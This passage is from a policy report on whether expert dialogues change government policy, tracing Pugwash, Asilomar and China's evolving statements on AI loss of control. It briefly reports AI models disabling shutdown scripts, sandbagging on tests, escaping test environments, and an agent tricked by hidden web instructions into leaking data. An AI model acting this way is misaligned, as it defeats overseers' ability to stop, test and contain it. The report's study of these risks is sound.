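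They also thought it would make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. The defence would make little difference against a full attack. But if one side struck first and destroyed all but 150 of the other's warheads, its defence could stop every warhead fired in return. Each side would therefore have a reason to attack first in a crisis.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista argues that this reasoning reached Soviet leaders through scientists who had met Americans at Pugwash and related meetings. The political scientist Emanuel Adler had made a similar case in 1992, treating arms-control specialists as an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose knowledge gives them authority with policymakers. In his account, the ideas came from American experts and spread to the Soviet Union, and Pugwash was a "switchboard" that connected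 people.

### Did the idea reach Soviet leaders?

Martin (2022), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, checks Evangelista's account step by step. The Americans brought the argument with them rather than developing it at the meetings, but the meetings do seem to have changed some important minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was apparently very sceptical. Later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic, according to two American scientists who had met him before and after.

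The physicist Frank von Hippel also dates these conversations to 1964. His 1989 *Physics Today* article, *Arms Control Physics*, describes two senior Soviet scientists who came to agree with the American view. One was Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion.

After President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues. According to von Hippel (2013), they recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive, and they asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The committee had a reason to bring up this history, because it wanted American scientists to oppose Reagan's plan. The letter is still fairly persuasive evidence, because the committee was crediting a rival country's scientists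 with teaching its own something important.

Some of the Soviet scientists could speak to Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, or to others who decided arms-control policy. Martin finds very little direct evidence that they used this access to argue against missile defence, though Soviet government secrecy could explain the lack of evidence. Officials did follow the debate. In 1967, a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official caught the leaders' attention by disagreeing about missile defence at a conference. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

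The Soviet government later repeated the scientists' reasoning in public and in private talks with the Americans. Its leaders therefore knew the argument but may not have believed it. Using the Americans' terms was also a convenient way to show they were ready to negotiate.

Because the Soviet Union was so centralised, persuading a few people could matter. The Soviet Foreign Ministry at first preferred to work with organisations that were more clearly pro-communist than Pugwash. Khrushchev overruled it after the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him that Pugwash was worthwhile. Evangelista thinks the top leader's support could likewise get a new policy adopted over the military's objections. Centralisation also meant that a good argument could have no effect if it didn't interest the leader.

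### What would have happened without Pugwash?

Some Soviet scientists, including people who never attended Pugwash, read the case against missile defence in American journals and came to oppose the technology on their own. Evangelista thinks these readers were unusually independent. Martin adds that the journals discussed American interests, whereas at a meeting a Soviet scientist could ask why a limit would also be good for Moscow, and ask again months later if the answer hadn't satisfied him. When the conferences began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss such questions in person. Pugwash therefore probably changed the views of some Soviet scientists who would otherwise have kept them for at least several more years.

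It is less clear that the treaty depended on those scientists. Brezhnev wanted an arms-control success to improve relations with Washington. American officials could make the same argument against missile defence in the official negotiations. Soviet leaders may also have concluded that the technology wouldn't work, in which case they gave up little by limiting it.

Martin thinks it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed for such reasons alone and that the scientists' concerns were crucial. That puts the chance that Pugwash made the difference at about 50% at most, and lower if the scientists may never have put their case to the leaders. Martin still counts the treaty as a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy. One reader of the study found this hard to reconcile with the odds, and the objection seems right. The treaty is good evidence that a dialogue can teach scientists a difficult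 idea, but much weaker evidence that it can change what a government does.

Martin also chose Pugwash because it might be one of the greatest successes of unofficial diplomacy, so the case shows how much a dialogue might achieve, not what one typically achieves. Even Pugwash's record was uneven. Its 1962 conference called full disarmament "realistic and urgent", but neither superpower disarmed.

Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, credited the conferences with much more. In a 1972 report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, he traced at least six international agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the treaties on missile defence and biological weapons. According to ISSF, a forum where historians review new work, he wrote the report to justify continued government support, which would have given him a strong reason to overstate Pugwash's influence.

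The history of biological weapons also suggests that a treaty does not prove that two governments understand each other. The United States renounced these weapons under President Nixon, and both superpowers signed the 1972 convention against them. But Soviet officials apparently suspected that the Americans had set a trap and were continuing in secret. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme and later defected, recalled taking American defensive research as a sign of a hidden offensive effort. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this, but the Soviet Union may not have believed any reassurance while it was cheating itself.

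Participants sometimes learned things that had little to do with weapons. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s and noticed that Soviet attitudes towards China had soured. In Prague in 1967, a Czech participant with links to intelligence told him that Moscow feared an American rapprochement with Beijing. As Nixon's national security adviser, Kissinger later helped bring about that rapprochement. He may well have reached the same conclusion without Pugwash, as Founders Pledge admits, since fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border in 1969 made the split obvious.

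### Distrust in Washington

American officials were often reluctant to learn from Pugwash because they suspected it of being a communist front. In 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd issued a report that called the conferences "communist conclaves" and portrayed American participants as dupes. Rubinson finds that the report did little damage under Kennedy, but President Johnson was more cautious. In 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, turned down two participants who asked for the presidential greeting that earlier conferences had received. A State Department official had warned Bundy of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery".

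That conference, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, then drew more criticism. The organisers announced that one of its working groups had unanimously opposed an American plan for a multilateral force within NATO. A senior State Department official replied that the statement served Soviet propaganda. Some people on the European left, meanwhile, suspected that Washington controlled the American group.

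The pressure affected what participants said. Bernard Feld, a physicist who chaired the American group, admitted that he had taken a more "establishment" position than usual at the next conference because he thought the US government was treating it as a test. Soviet scientists also had to repeat enough of their government's line to keep its support. A listener who took either side's statements as private opinion would have been misled.

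Eaton's money made the suspicion worse. He publicly praised cooperation with the Soviet Union and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The American scientists tried to distance themselves from him, but they were so short of funds that in 1967 a fundraiser still asked him for $10,000. Open Philanthropy noted in a 2019 discussion of Pugwash's history that Pugwash found it hard to raise even fairly small sums. This supports Guest and colleagues' advice that AI dialogues should look for funders neither side sees as partisan.

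Historians have found the influence of the Pugwash conferences hard to establish, partly because participants preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person and many government records remain secret. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) think that Pugwash arguably had an indirect influence on the climate of opinion and may have had a direct influence on policy. Some critics argue that campaigning scientists mainly served Soviet foreign policy without knowing it.

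Insiders wrote much of the early history of Pugwash. For decades its main historian was Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran it and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Newer work draws on archives in many countries but largely addresses questions other than its impact. In the closing chapter of Kraft and Sachse's book, Evangelista finds many of the book's chapters "curiously devoid" of discussion of Pugwash's impact on war and peace.

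### Asilomar

Biologists moved from discussion to rules much faster. By the early 1970s they could combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could safely resume.

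The scientists recommended stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, the American agency that funded much of this research, issued guidelines based on the recommendations in 1976. Funders in other countries adopted similar rules.

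Most of the people who would have to follow the rules set at Asilomar were colleagues of the scientists who met there, and an agency could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the rules. The scientists didn't have to win over a president or a rival government. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes, which would have been harder to agree on.

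Researchers then learned more by doing the experiments, and the feared accidents didn't happen. Within a few years the agency relaxed many of its rules. The danger turned out to be smaller than Asilomar had led people to fear, but the scientists had good reason to be careful when they knew so little, and their rules were easy to loosen as understanding improved. An AI dialogue could follow this example by recommending temporary precautions, along with research to find out whether they are necessary.

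### Israelis and Palestinians

The psychologist Herbert Kelman spent decades holding private meetings between influential Israelis and Palestinians, using a workshop method that facilitators have adapted for AI. Supporters credit the workshops with helping to bring about the Oslo Accords of 1993. Kelman thought they could contribute by preparing people who might later negotiate, supplying ideas, and creating a political climate in which negotiations were possible.

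The accords came out of separate secret talks in Norway. If the workshops contributed, it was probably through the people who attended and the ideas they discussed, and that influence is hard to trace. An Israeli government more willing to negotiate had also come to power in 1992. Founders Pledge warns that self-promotion makes some claims of such influence hard to judge.

Dalia Dassa Kaye studied unofficial talks on Middle East security and concluded that they mainly affected elites. The talks created a large network of influential people more open to cooperation and dialogue, but had less effect on policy. This is some evidence that dialogues can change what participants believe, though Kaye's finding is about their attitudes to cooperation, not their understanding of a technical subject.

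### A statistical comparison

Tobias Böhmelt compared official and unofficial mediation across many conflicts. Official mediation was generally more effective, and it was about 1.2 times as effective when accompanied by unofficial talks as it was alone.

This could be a real benefit, but it could also arise because the two groups of conflicts were different to begin with. Suppose official mediation succeeds in 60% of easy conflicts and 30% of hard ones, and unofficial talks make no difference. If 60% of the conflicts that had both kinds of talks were easy, the success rate in that group would be

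0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%.

If only a third of the conflicts with official mediation alone were easy, the success rate for that group would be 40%. Adding unofficial talks would then seem to make mediation 1.2 times as effective, even though they had no effect. If people instead organise unofficial talks mostly for the hardest conflicts, a simple comparison would understate their benefit. For reasons like this, Founders Pledge treats the result as weak evidence. The result is also about whether mediation succeeded, so it can't show whether the talks improved anyone's understanding.

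### Which conditions hold for AI?

Missile defence and gene splicing both raised technical questions that experts could answer. An engineer could compare the cost of a warhead with the cost of stopping it, and a biologist could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory. Researchers can answer some questions about AI in a similar way, such as how often a test catches a deceptive model, or whether a safety measure still works when someone tries to get round it. They can't measure the chance of permanently losing control of AI this way, and months of argument between forecasters did little to resolve their disagreement about it. The historical cases therefore support dialogues about tests and safeguards more than dialogues about the probability of catastrophe.

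With AI, even a convincing answer may be harder to act on than it was with missile defences. Soviet leaders had little to lose by giving up most of theirs if they doubted that the defences would work. Advanced AI does work and makes money, so a government that fully understood the danger might still decide that the benefits were worth the risk.

The successful cases also involved people who could reach decision-makers. Wiesner became one himself, and some Soviet scientists knew Brezhnev's circle. Soviet participants in Pugwash had closer ties to their government than the Americans did, and Guest and colleagues suggest the same is probably true of Chinese participants in AI dialogues today. Such ties help spread understanding only if participants feel free to report unwelcome conclusions.

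Repeated meetings seem to have mattered too. The head of the Soviet delegation changed his mind after several conversations. IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also meet repeatedly. Guest and colleagues point out that inviting the same people each time builds stronger relationships but reaches fewer newcomers. Pugwash's pace would be too slow for AI. Eight years passed between the 1964 conversations and the 1972 treaty, whereas the scientists at the latest IDAIS meeting were worried about attacks that might become possible within a year.

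In each diplomatic case, political events had made leaders more willing to listen: the missile crisis before the test ban, Brezhnev's wish for an agreement before the missile treaty, and a change of government before Oslo. Organisers can't create such an opening, but they can have an explanation and a proposal ready when it comes. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model may have been such an opening, as it helped to bring the American and Chinese governments back to talks in 2026.

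AI scientists also have far more contact with one another than nuclear scientists had in 1957. They read the same papers and can test some of the same models, so a dialogue is less likely to be the only place a foreign expert could hear an argument.

The largest difference is that private companies now hold much of the knowledge. In the 1960s governments controlled nuclear weapons, and some of the American scientists at Pugwash, including Feld, had helped to build the first ones. In 1975 most gene-splicing research took place in universities with public money, and Genentech, one of the first companies founded to exploit the technique, didn't yet exist. Frontier AI companies know the most about how their unreleased models behave, and have commercial reasons to keep some of that private. Professors and former officials at a dialogue could therefore spend days discussing dangers that people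 outside the room understand better. If company researchers attend, they can bring that knowledge, and may be able to change how their employers test a model without first convincing a minister. But no funding agency can make their competitors do the same, as one could after Asilomar.

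## Did dialogues change how China's leaders see AI risk?

If Soviet leaders heard the American case against missile defence, they heard it through a few scientists who had met Americans and could also speak to their own government. China has scientists and former officials in a similar position today. Its leaders have also changed how they talk about AI risk since 2023, and much of that change was public. China is therefore the best-documented recent case in which dialogues might have influenced a government.

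### How the language changed

Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risks from AI before the country's leaders did. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), dates their concern to the late 2010s. In 2021 the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan chaired a committee advising the science ministry, which published ethical norms with a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The binding rules of those years instead covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, in 2023, chatbots that might produce politically sensitive text.

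In May 2023, Chinese academics and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, several of China's best-known AI scientists signed the first IDAIS statement, and in November the Chinese government signed the Bletchley summit declaration.

Senior Chinese officials then began to address AI risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) and *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* from DigiChina, a Stanford forum of China specialists.

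| Date | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Premier Li Qiang, at Davos | Human control over AI is a red line |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the Party's goals for about five years | China should institute "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" |
| September 2024 | TC260, a cybersecurity committee of the national standards body | Future AI might copy itself and seek power |
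| January 2025 | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, at Davos | AI needs safety measures as a car needs brakes |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping, at a Politburo study session | AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| September 2025 | TC260 | "Preventing loss of control" becomes a principle of AI governance |
| January 2026 | Xi, at a Politburo study session | A warning about loss of control over future technologies in general |
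| July 2026 | Xi, at the World AI Conference | A public warning about loss of control of AI in particular |
| September 2026 | TC260 | AI that improves itself may outrun human control |

The Third Plenum's decision is weak evidence that the dialogues changed how China's leaders see AI risk. It came four months after the IDAIS scientists had taken their red lines to officials in Beijing, and in it the Party placed AI safety alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. But according to Singer and colleagues, the official explanation of the decision listed risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", none of which is an IDAIS red line. If the scientists had persuaded the Party leadership to worry about AI that deceives its makers, the explanation ought to have shown some sign of it.

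TC260's first safety framework, published two months later, is a closer match. It warns that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The IDAIS red lines from Beijing had included both self-copying and power-seeking. This resemblance is some of the best support for Ya-Qin Zhang's claim that governments used IDAIS statements when writing policy, but it is only a resemblance. Both ideas were common in the research literature, and self-awareness wasn't on the IDAIS list, so the drafters weren't simply copying it.

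Xi's own reference to loss of control came last, in the *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called on his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who wrote for DigiChina, knows of no earlier occasion when Xi spoke specifically about losing control of AI. However, the sentence came near the end of the speech, and the summary in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) omits it, keeping only the older formula that AI must always be under human control. This proves little, because any summary leaves things out, but whoever wrote it apparently didn't think loss of control was the main news.

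### Four people and an institute

Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents to find out how China got its own AI safety institute. They credit a group of policy entrepreneurs, four of whom stand out. Policy entrepreneurs are people who use their expertise and connections to turn an idea into policy.

Four Chinese figures could hear an argument abroad and repeat it to people with influence at home. Andrew Yao is one of the IDAIS conveners, and Xi has praised his scientific work in a public letter. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Yao said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and signed two of the first three IDAIS statements. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Tsinghua centre that holds the dialogue with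 Brookings. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council about extinction and sits on a committee that helps shape China's AI policy.

China's plan for an AI safety institute has a clearer foreign origin than the concern behind it. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley in November 2023. At a Beijing conference the following June, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when remarks by Max Tegmark, an American AI researcher, raised the idea of a Chinese equivalent. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become that institute. Nearly all of them were included in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and government think tanks, with Tsinghua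 at its centre. A document from the launch included calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning of systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

Singer and colleagues conclude that the presence of leading Chinese figures in international forums "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority", although one that ranked below economic growth. This is plausible, because an official can more easily raise an unusual danger if a Turing Award winner and the official's own government have already publicly acknowledged it.

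But the study mostly credits things other than dialogues. Its two leading examples are the Bletchley summit and the Center for AI Safety's statement, which people could sign without meeting anyone. The IDAIS meeting in Oxford appears as one event among several. Oliver Guest, one of the study's three authors, had also co-written the 2023 report that proposed dialogues as a way to raise concern and understanding, so the study isn't fully independent support for that idea.

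The study also gives better evidence of how experts built an institute than of whether they changed a leader's mind. Singer and colleagues think Xi's remarks in April 2025 suggest that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership. Yet the expert who briefed the Politburo that month was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who isn't one of the four. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), Zheng had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. Three months after the briefing, he warned that AI that controls its own training could become something humans can't predict or control. He may have got this idea from colleagues who attend dialogues or from publicly available technical papers.

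Singer and colleagues wrote that the World AI Conference of July 2025 would show how seriously China's top leaders took frontier safety. CnAISDA had gained standing by then. It hosted the conference's first plenary session on safety, where an official of the state planning commission confirmed for the first time that CnAISDA had government support. But the leaders' message had barely changed. Concordia AI found that Premier Li's speech at the conference closely resembled the one he had given a year earlier.

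### Other explanations

Some of the concern began in China. Xue's committee wrote that AI must always be under human control. That was two years before IDAIS existed and five years before Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces China's willingness to discuss global AI governance back to at least 2017. MIRI wants governments to coordinate and so has a reason to collect encouraging statements, but the early ones suggest that recent dialogues did not create the interest. Domestic and foreign ideas are hard to separate, though, because Xue and Fu Ying, who led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, both have many foreign contacts.

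Xi's speechwriters probably borrowed some of his wording from the regulators. In Shanghai he distinguished "inherent and secondary" risks, terms that TC260 uses to classify AI dangers. The law scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the 2024 framework concentrated on inherent risks and risks in use, and that the 2025 version gave more attention to secondary ones. If dialogues affected the speech, they may have done so through the officials and experts who drafted the frameworks, whose names rarely appear in accounts of IDAIS.

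China's leaders may also have wanted a role in international discussions of AI. Singer and colleagues accept that this probably explains most of the government's support for CnAISDA. In mid-2025 the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. By July 2026, according to DW, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish China's own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai.

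Diplomatic ambition is a weaker explanation for what the Party told its own members. In a study guide to the Third Plenum, for example, it instructed cadres not to sacrifice safety for development. Officials who wanted only to impress foreigners would not have needed to tell cadres this.

A more sceptical reading is that Beijing mainly fears losing political control. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), written for an American think tank, argues that Americans debate safety against speed while China debates control against speed, and that the Party worries most about its command of information and social order. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk and started with political security. He warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025)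 adds that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so foreigners find it harder to tell which one an official means. Lee's account explains Chinese regulation well, but a fear of political unrest wouldn't lead a standards committee to write about AI that copies itself.

China's own progress in AI may have mattered more than the dialogues. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, thinks that Chinese decision-makers saw the dangers of the underlying models as remote while China's models lagged, and paid more attention as they approached the frontier. Wen similarly attributes the newest framework's emphasis on AI agents to a leap in what models can do. By then, Chinese officials had practical experience with the risks of agents. In March 2026, according to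 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw, a popular agent, into leaking data.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also supports this explanation. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The framework shows understanding as well as concern, because it explains what can go wrong and why this makes tests less reliable. It credits the examples to industry reports, which the drafters could read without a dialogue, though a dialogue might have helped them recognise which reports mattered.

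Lu's explanation is also incomplete, because TC260 was already writing about self-copying AI in September 2024, four months before the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that could compete with the best. Growing capabilities better explain why Xi spoke when he did than where the ideas came from.

Anthropic's Mythos, a foreign model, also mattered, and not only because it helped bring the two governments back to talks. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's most respected foreign-policy think tanks, published an essay that warned of loss of control and, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, pointed to Mythos as an example of the risks. The essay also cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio led after Bletchley with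 help from Chinese scientists. International scientific work clearly reached a Chinese institution that advises on foreign policy, but it did so through a published report rather than through a participant in a private meeting.

These causes most likely worked together. Foreign contacts gave Chinese experts a template for an institute, more standing at home, and probably some of their vocabulary. Powerful AI models then gave leaders a reason to listen. Private dialogues were only one of many kinds of contact, and Chinese regulators would probably have started writing about loss of control without them, though perhaps later or in vaguer terms.

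### What Xi may mean by "loss of control"

Like Kimmel, Arcesati warns in the DigiChina forum that "control" has several meanings in Chinese AI policy, including political control. She thinks "loss of control" (*shikong*) most likely refers to systems that misbehave, but she doubts that the speech shows concern about misalignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theoretical journal suggested the broader idea that people should keep their own judgement and power in an age of thinking machines. That could be a concern even if every AI system did exactly what its makers wanted.

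Arcesati sees one hint of a concern closer to misalignment: Xi mentioned "inherent" risks, which might mean flaws in the models themselves. The hint is weaker if he was using TC260's categories. TC260 counts deception of testers as an inherent risk, but also invented facts, biased training data, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. It lists AI escaping human control as a secondary risk. So a leader who took "inherent risks" seriously might be thinking mainly about American export controls.

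The regulators have been much more explicit than Xi. In 2025 TC260 added the possibility that AI could suddenly become much more intelligent and then try to gather resources and power. An expert later explained on the internet regulator's website that the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including "AI breaking loose". The people who draft China's technical documents seem to know the alignment researchers' argument, but it isn't clear that their superiors do.

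Knowing the argument for AI risk also doesn't make someone treat the risk as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. Efforts to explain AI risk would therefore look successful in a survey of officials' knowledge, but might not in a survey of their concern.

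### What companies and regulators did

CnAISDA has not become a Chinese version of the British institute, which tests models before and after release. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models in China. But some of its members do. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines for self-copying, deception and other dangers, and they later tested 18 leading models against those red lines. The link with dialogues is unusually direct, since researchers from the laboratory and the head of Concordia AI signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the same week the framework came out. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, has also invited companies to register for safety evaluations in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

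Chinese scientists are publishing much more safety research. Concordia AI counted about seven papers a month on frontier safety from Chinese institutions in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI's count was about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Dialogues may have encouraged some of this work, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also gave researchers everywhere something new to study.

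Chinese companies have mostly made promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI was the only Chinese firm among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which require developers to say what level of risk would lead them to act. Two more Chinese firms, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined at the time of the Paris summit. In December 2024 a Chinese industry alliance announced its own commitments, with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Five more had signed by July 2025. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models and support research on frontier risks. Singer and colleagues regard these commitments as a foreign idea that China adapted for itself.

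The domestic pledge became vaguer as it grew. Under the 2025 revision, companies were to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but the revision didn't define those risks and dropped the earlier mention of agents and robots. Companies described how they were carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too generic to show what any one firm did. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those tests have ever delayed a release.

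China's binding rules have mostly addressed older concerns. By the end of 2024 the government had registered 302 public AI systems, after assessments that tested for banned content and discrimination, among other things. The first draft of TC260's method for testing generative AI also mentioned deception and biological weapons as long-term risks, but IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* reports that the first draft of the national standard based on that method no longer mentioned them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards still focused on current harms.

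The three frameworks that discuss loss of control are not binding. Wen compares the latest one to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's behaviour. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that many academic debates about AI governance seem to have little influence on policy, and that the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding laws.

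Rules for agents have moved further. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave final decisions with the user. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court that makes providers of generative AI programs liable only if they were at fault. But according to an official commentary on the opinion, developers owe more care when their systems are more autonomous. This gives companies a financial reason to keep agents under control, whether or not the judges considered the risk of human extinction.

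By autumn 2026 some Chinese developers were acting more cautiously. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September, followed in October by new limits on the use of Kimi models for cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. But these changes came during a wave of AI-assisted hacking, which would have worried companies even without the dialogues. The same newsletter's tests of frontier models in early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. At least seven Chinese developers release highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and its maker can't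 recall it. Fu Ying has defended this practice against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find, though the two later signed the same IDAIS statement on AI that escapes control.

The government, meanwhile, wants faster adoption. Its "AI+" plan aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Lee reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". Officials who feared losing control of AI could still suspect an American company of trying to hold China back, so the ministry's response doesn't prove that Beijing thinks the danger is imaginary.

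## Do global summits and UN meetings reach the rest of the world?

Most countries have nobody like Andrew Yao or Fu Ying, who can hear an argument at a foreign meeting and repeat it to people near the top of government. The small AI safety dialogues also mostly involve Chinese and Western experts. A minister from Kenya or Malaysia is more likely to hear about the dangers of advanced AI at one of the global AI summits, which began in 2023, or at the United Nations' AI dialogue, which first met in July 2026.

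### From safety to impact

The first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was small and mostly about severe risks. About 100 people attended, and one roundtable discussed loss of control. According to the chairs' summaries from the UK government (2023), its participants called for rigorous tests of models in secure environments and more work on how loss of control could happen. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed, so some governments outside the rich world endorsed this concern from the start. But their signatures don't show that policymakers in those countries understood the risks.

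The first two summits had practical results. Bletchley led to the British and American safety institutes and an expert report on AI. According to the chair's statement from the UK government, the report's advisory panel would include representatives of the participating countries. At Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some developers may have learned more from these commitments than from the speeches, because a company must work out what could go wrong before it can name the risks that would make it act.

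France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and a year later India called its own the AI Impact Summit. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the Paris meeting as dominated by enthusiasm for deregulation and hostility to talk of safety in the first months of Trump's second term. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. Ignorance of the risks can't explain Britain's refusal, since it had hosted the first summit and ran a large safety institute. China launched its own institute at the Paris summit.

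The Delhi summit drew 600,000 people, compared with 100 at Bletchley and over 1,000 in Paris, according to Alanoca and Okolo, though the Delhi figure probably includes many visitors to the exhibition. It was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and the first in a lower-income country. Alanoca and Okolo thought its main programme continued the move in Paris away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI companies.

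### Dilution or a wider audience?

These changes could mean that the summits have lost the purpose that made them useful. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the growing participation but raises the concern that it could reduce sustained work on frontier AI. Each host sets its own agenda, and the series has no permanent secretariat to keep work on a subject going from one year to the next. The paper recommends separate streams of participation, with technical meetings alongside the public event. The proposal comes partly from people who want severe risks to stay on the agenda, including co-author Yoshua Bengio.

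Alternatively, Bletchley's agenda may have suited the few countries that build frontier models, and a wider audience may have brought other urgent needs. About 2.2 billion people are still offline. An official whose country's schools have no internet connection has good reason to ask how her country will benefit from AI before asking how AI might escape human control.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different outcomes. If one in a thousand of Delhi's recorded participants heard an hour-long talk on loss of control, that would be 600 people, six times the attendance at Bletchley. Each would have learned much less than someone who spent two days on the subject, and few would have had a minister's authority. Still, a large open summit attracts more newcomers to the subject, the group whose views changed most after the Harvard lecture.

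Alanoca and Okolo's criticisms also cast some doubt on whether Delhi gave poorer countries control of the agenda. On the day the heads of the big technology companies attended, organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions. The only all-women panel, which raised some of these complaints, met in a distant room in the last session of the last day. If companies took the place on the agenda that safety used to have, officials may have learned more about products than about severe risks or their own countries' needs.

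People who work on AI safety have responded by organising their own events around the summits. These keep AI safety under discussion, but officials have to know about them and choose to go, so the events probably reach mostly people who are already interested.

### The first UN Dialogue

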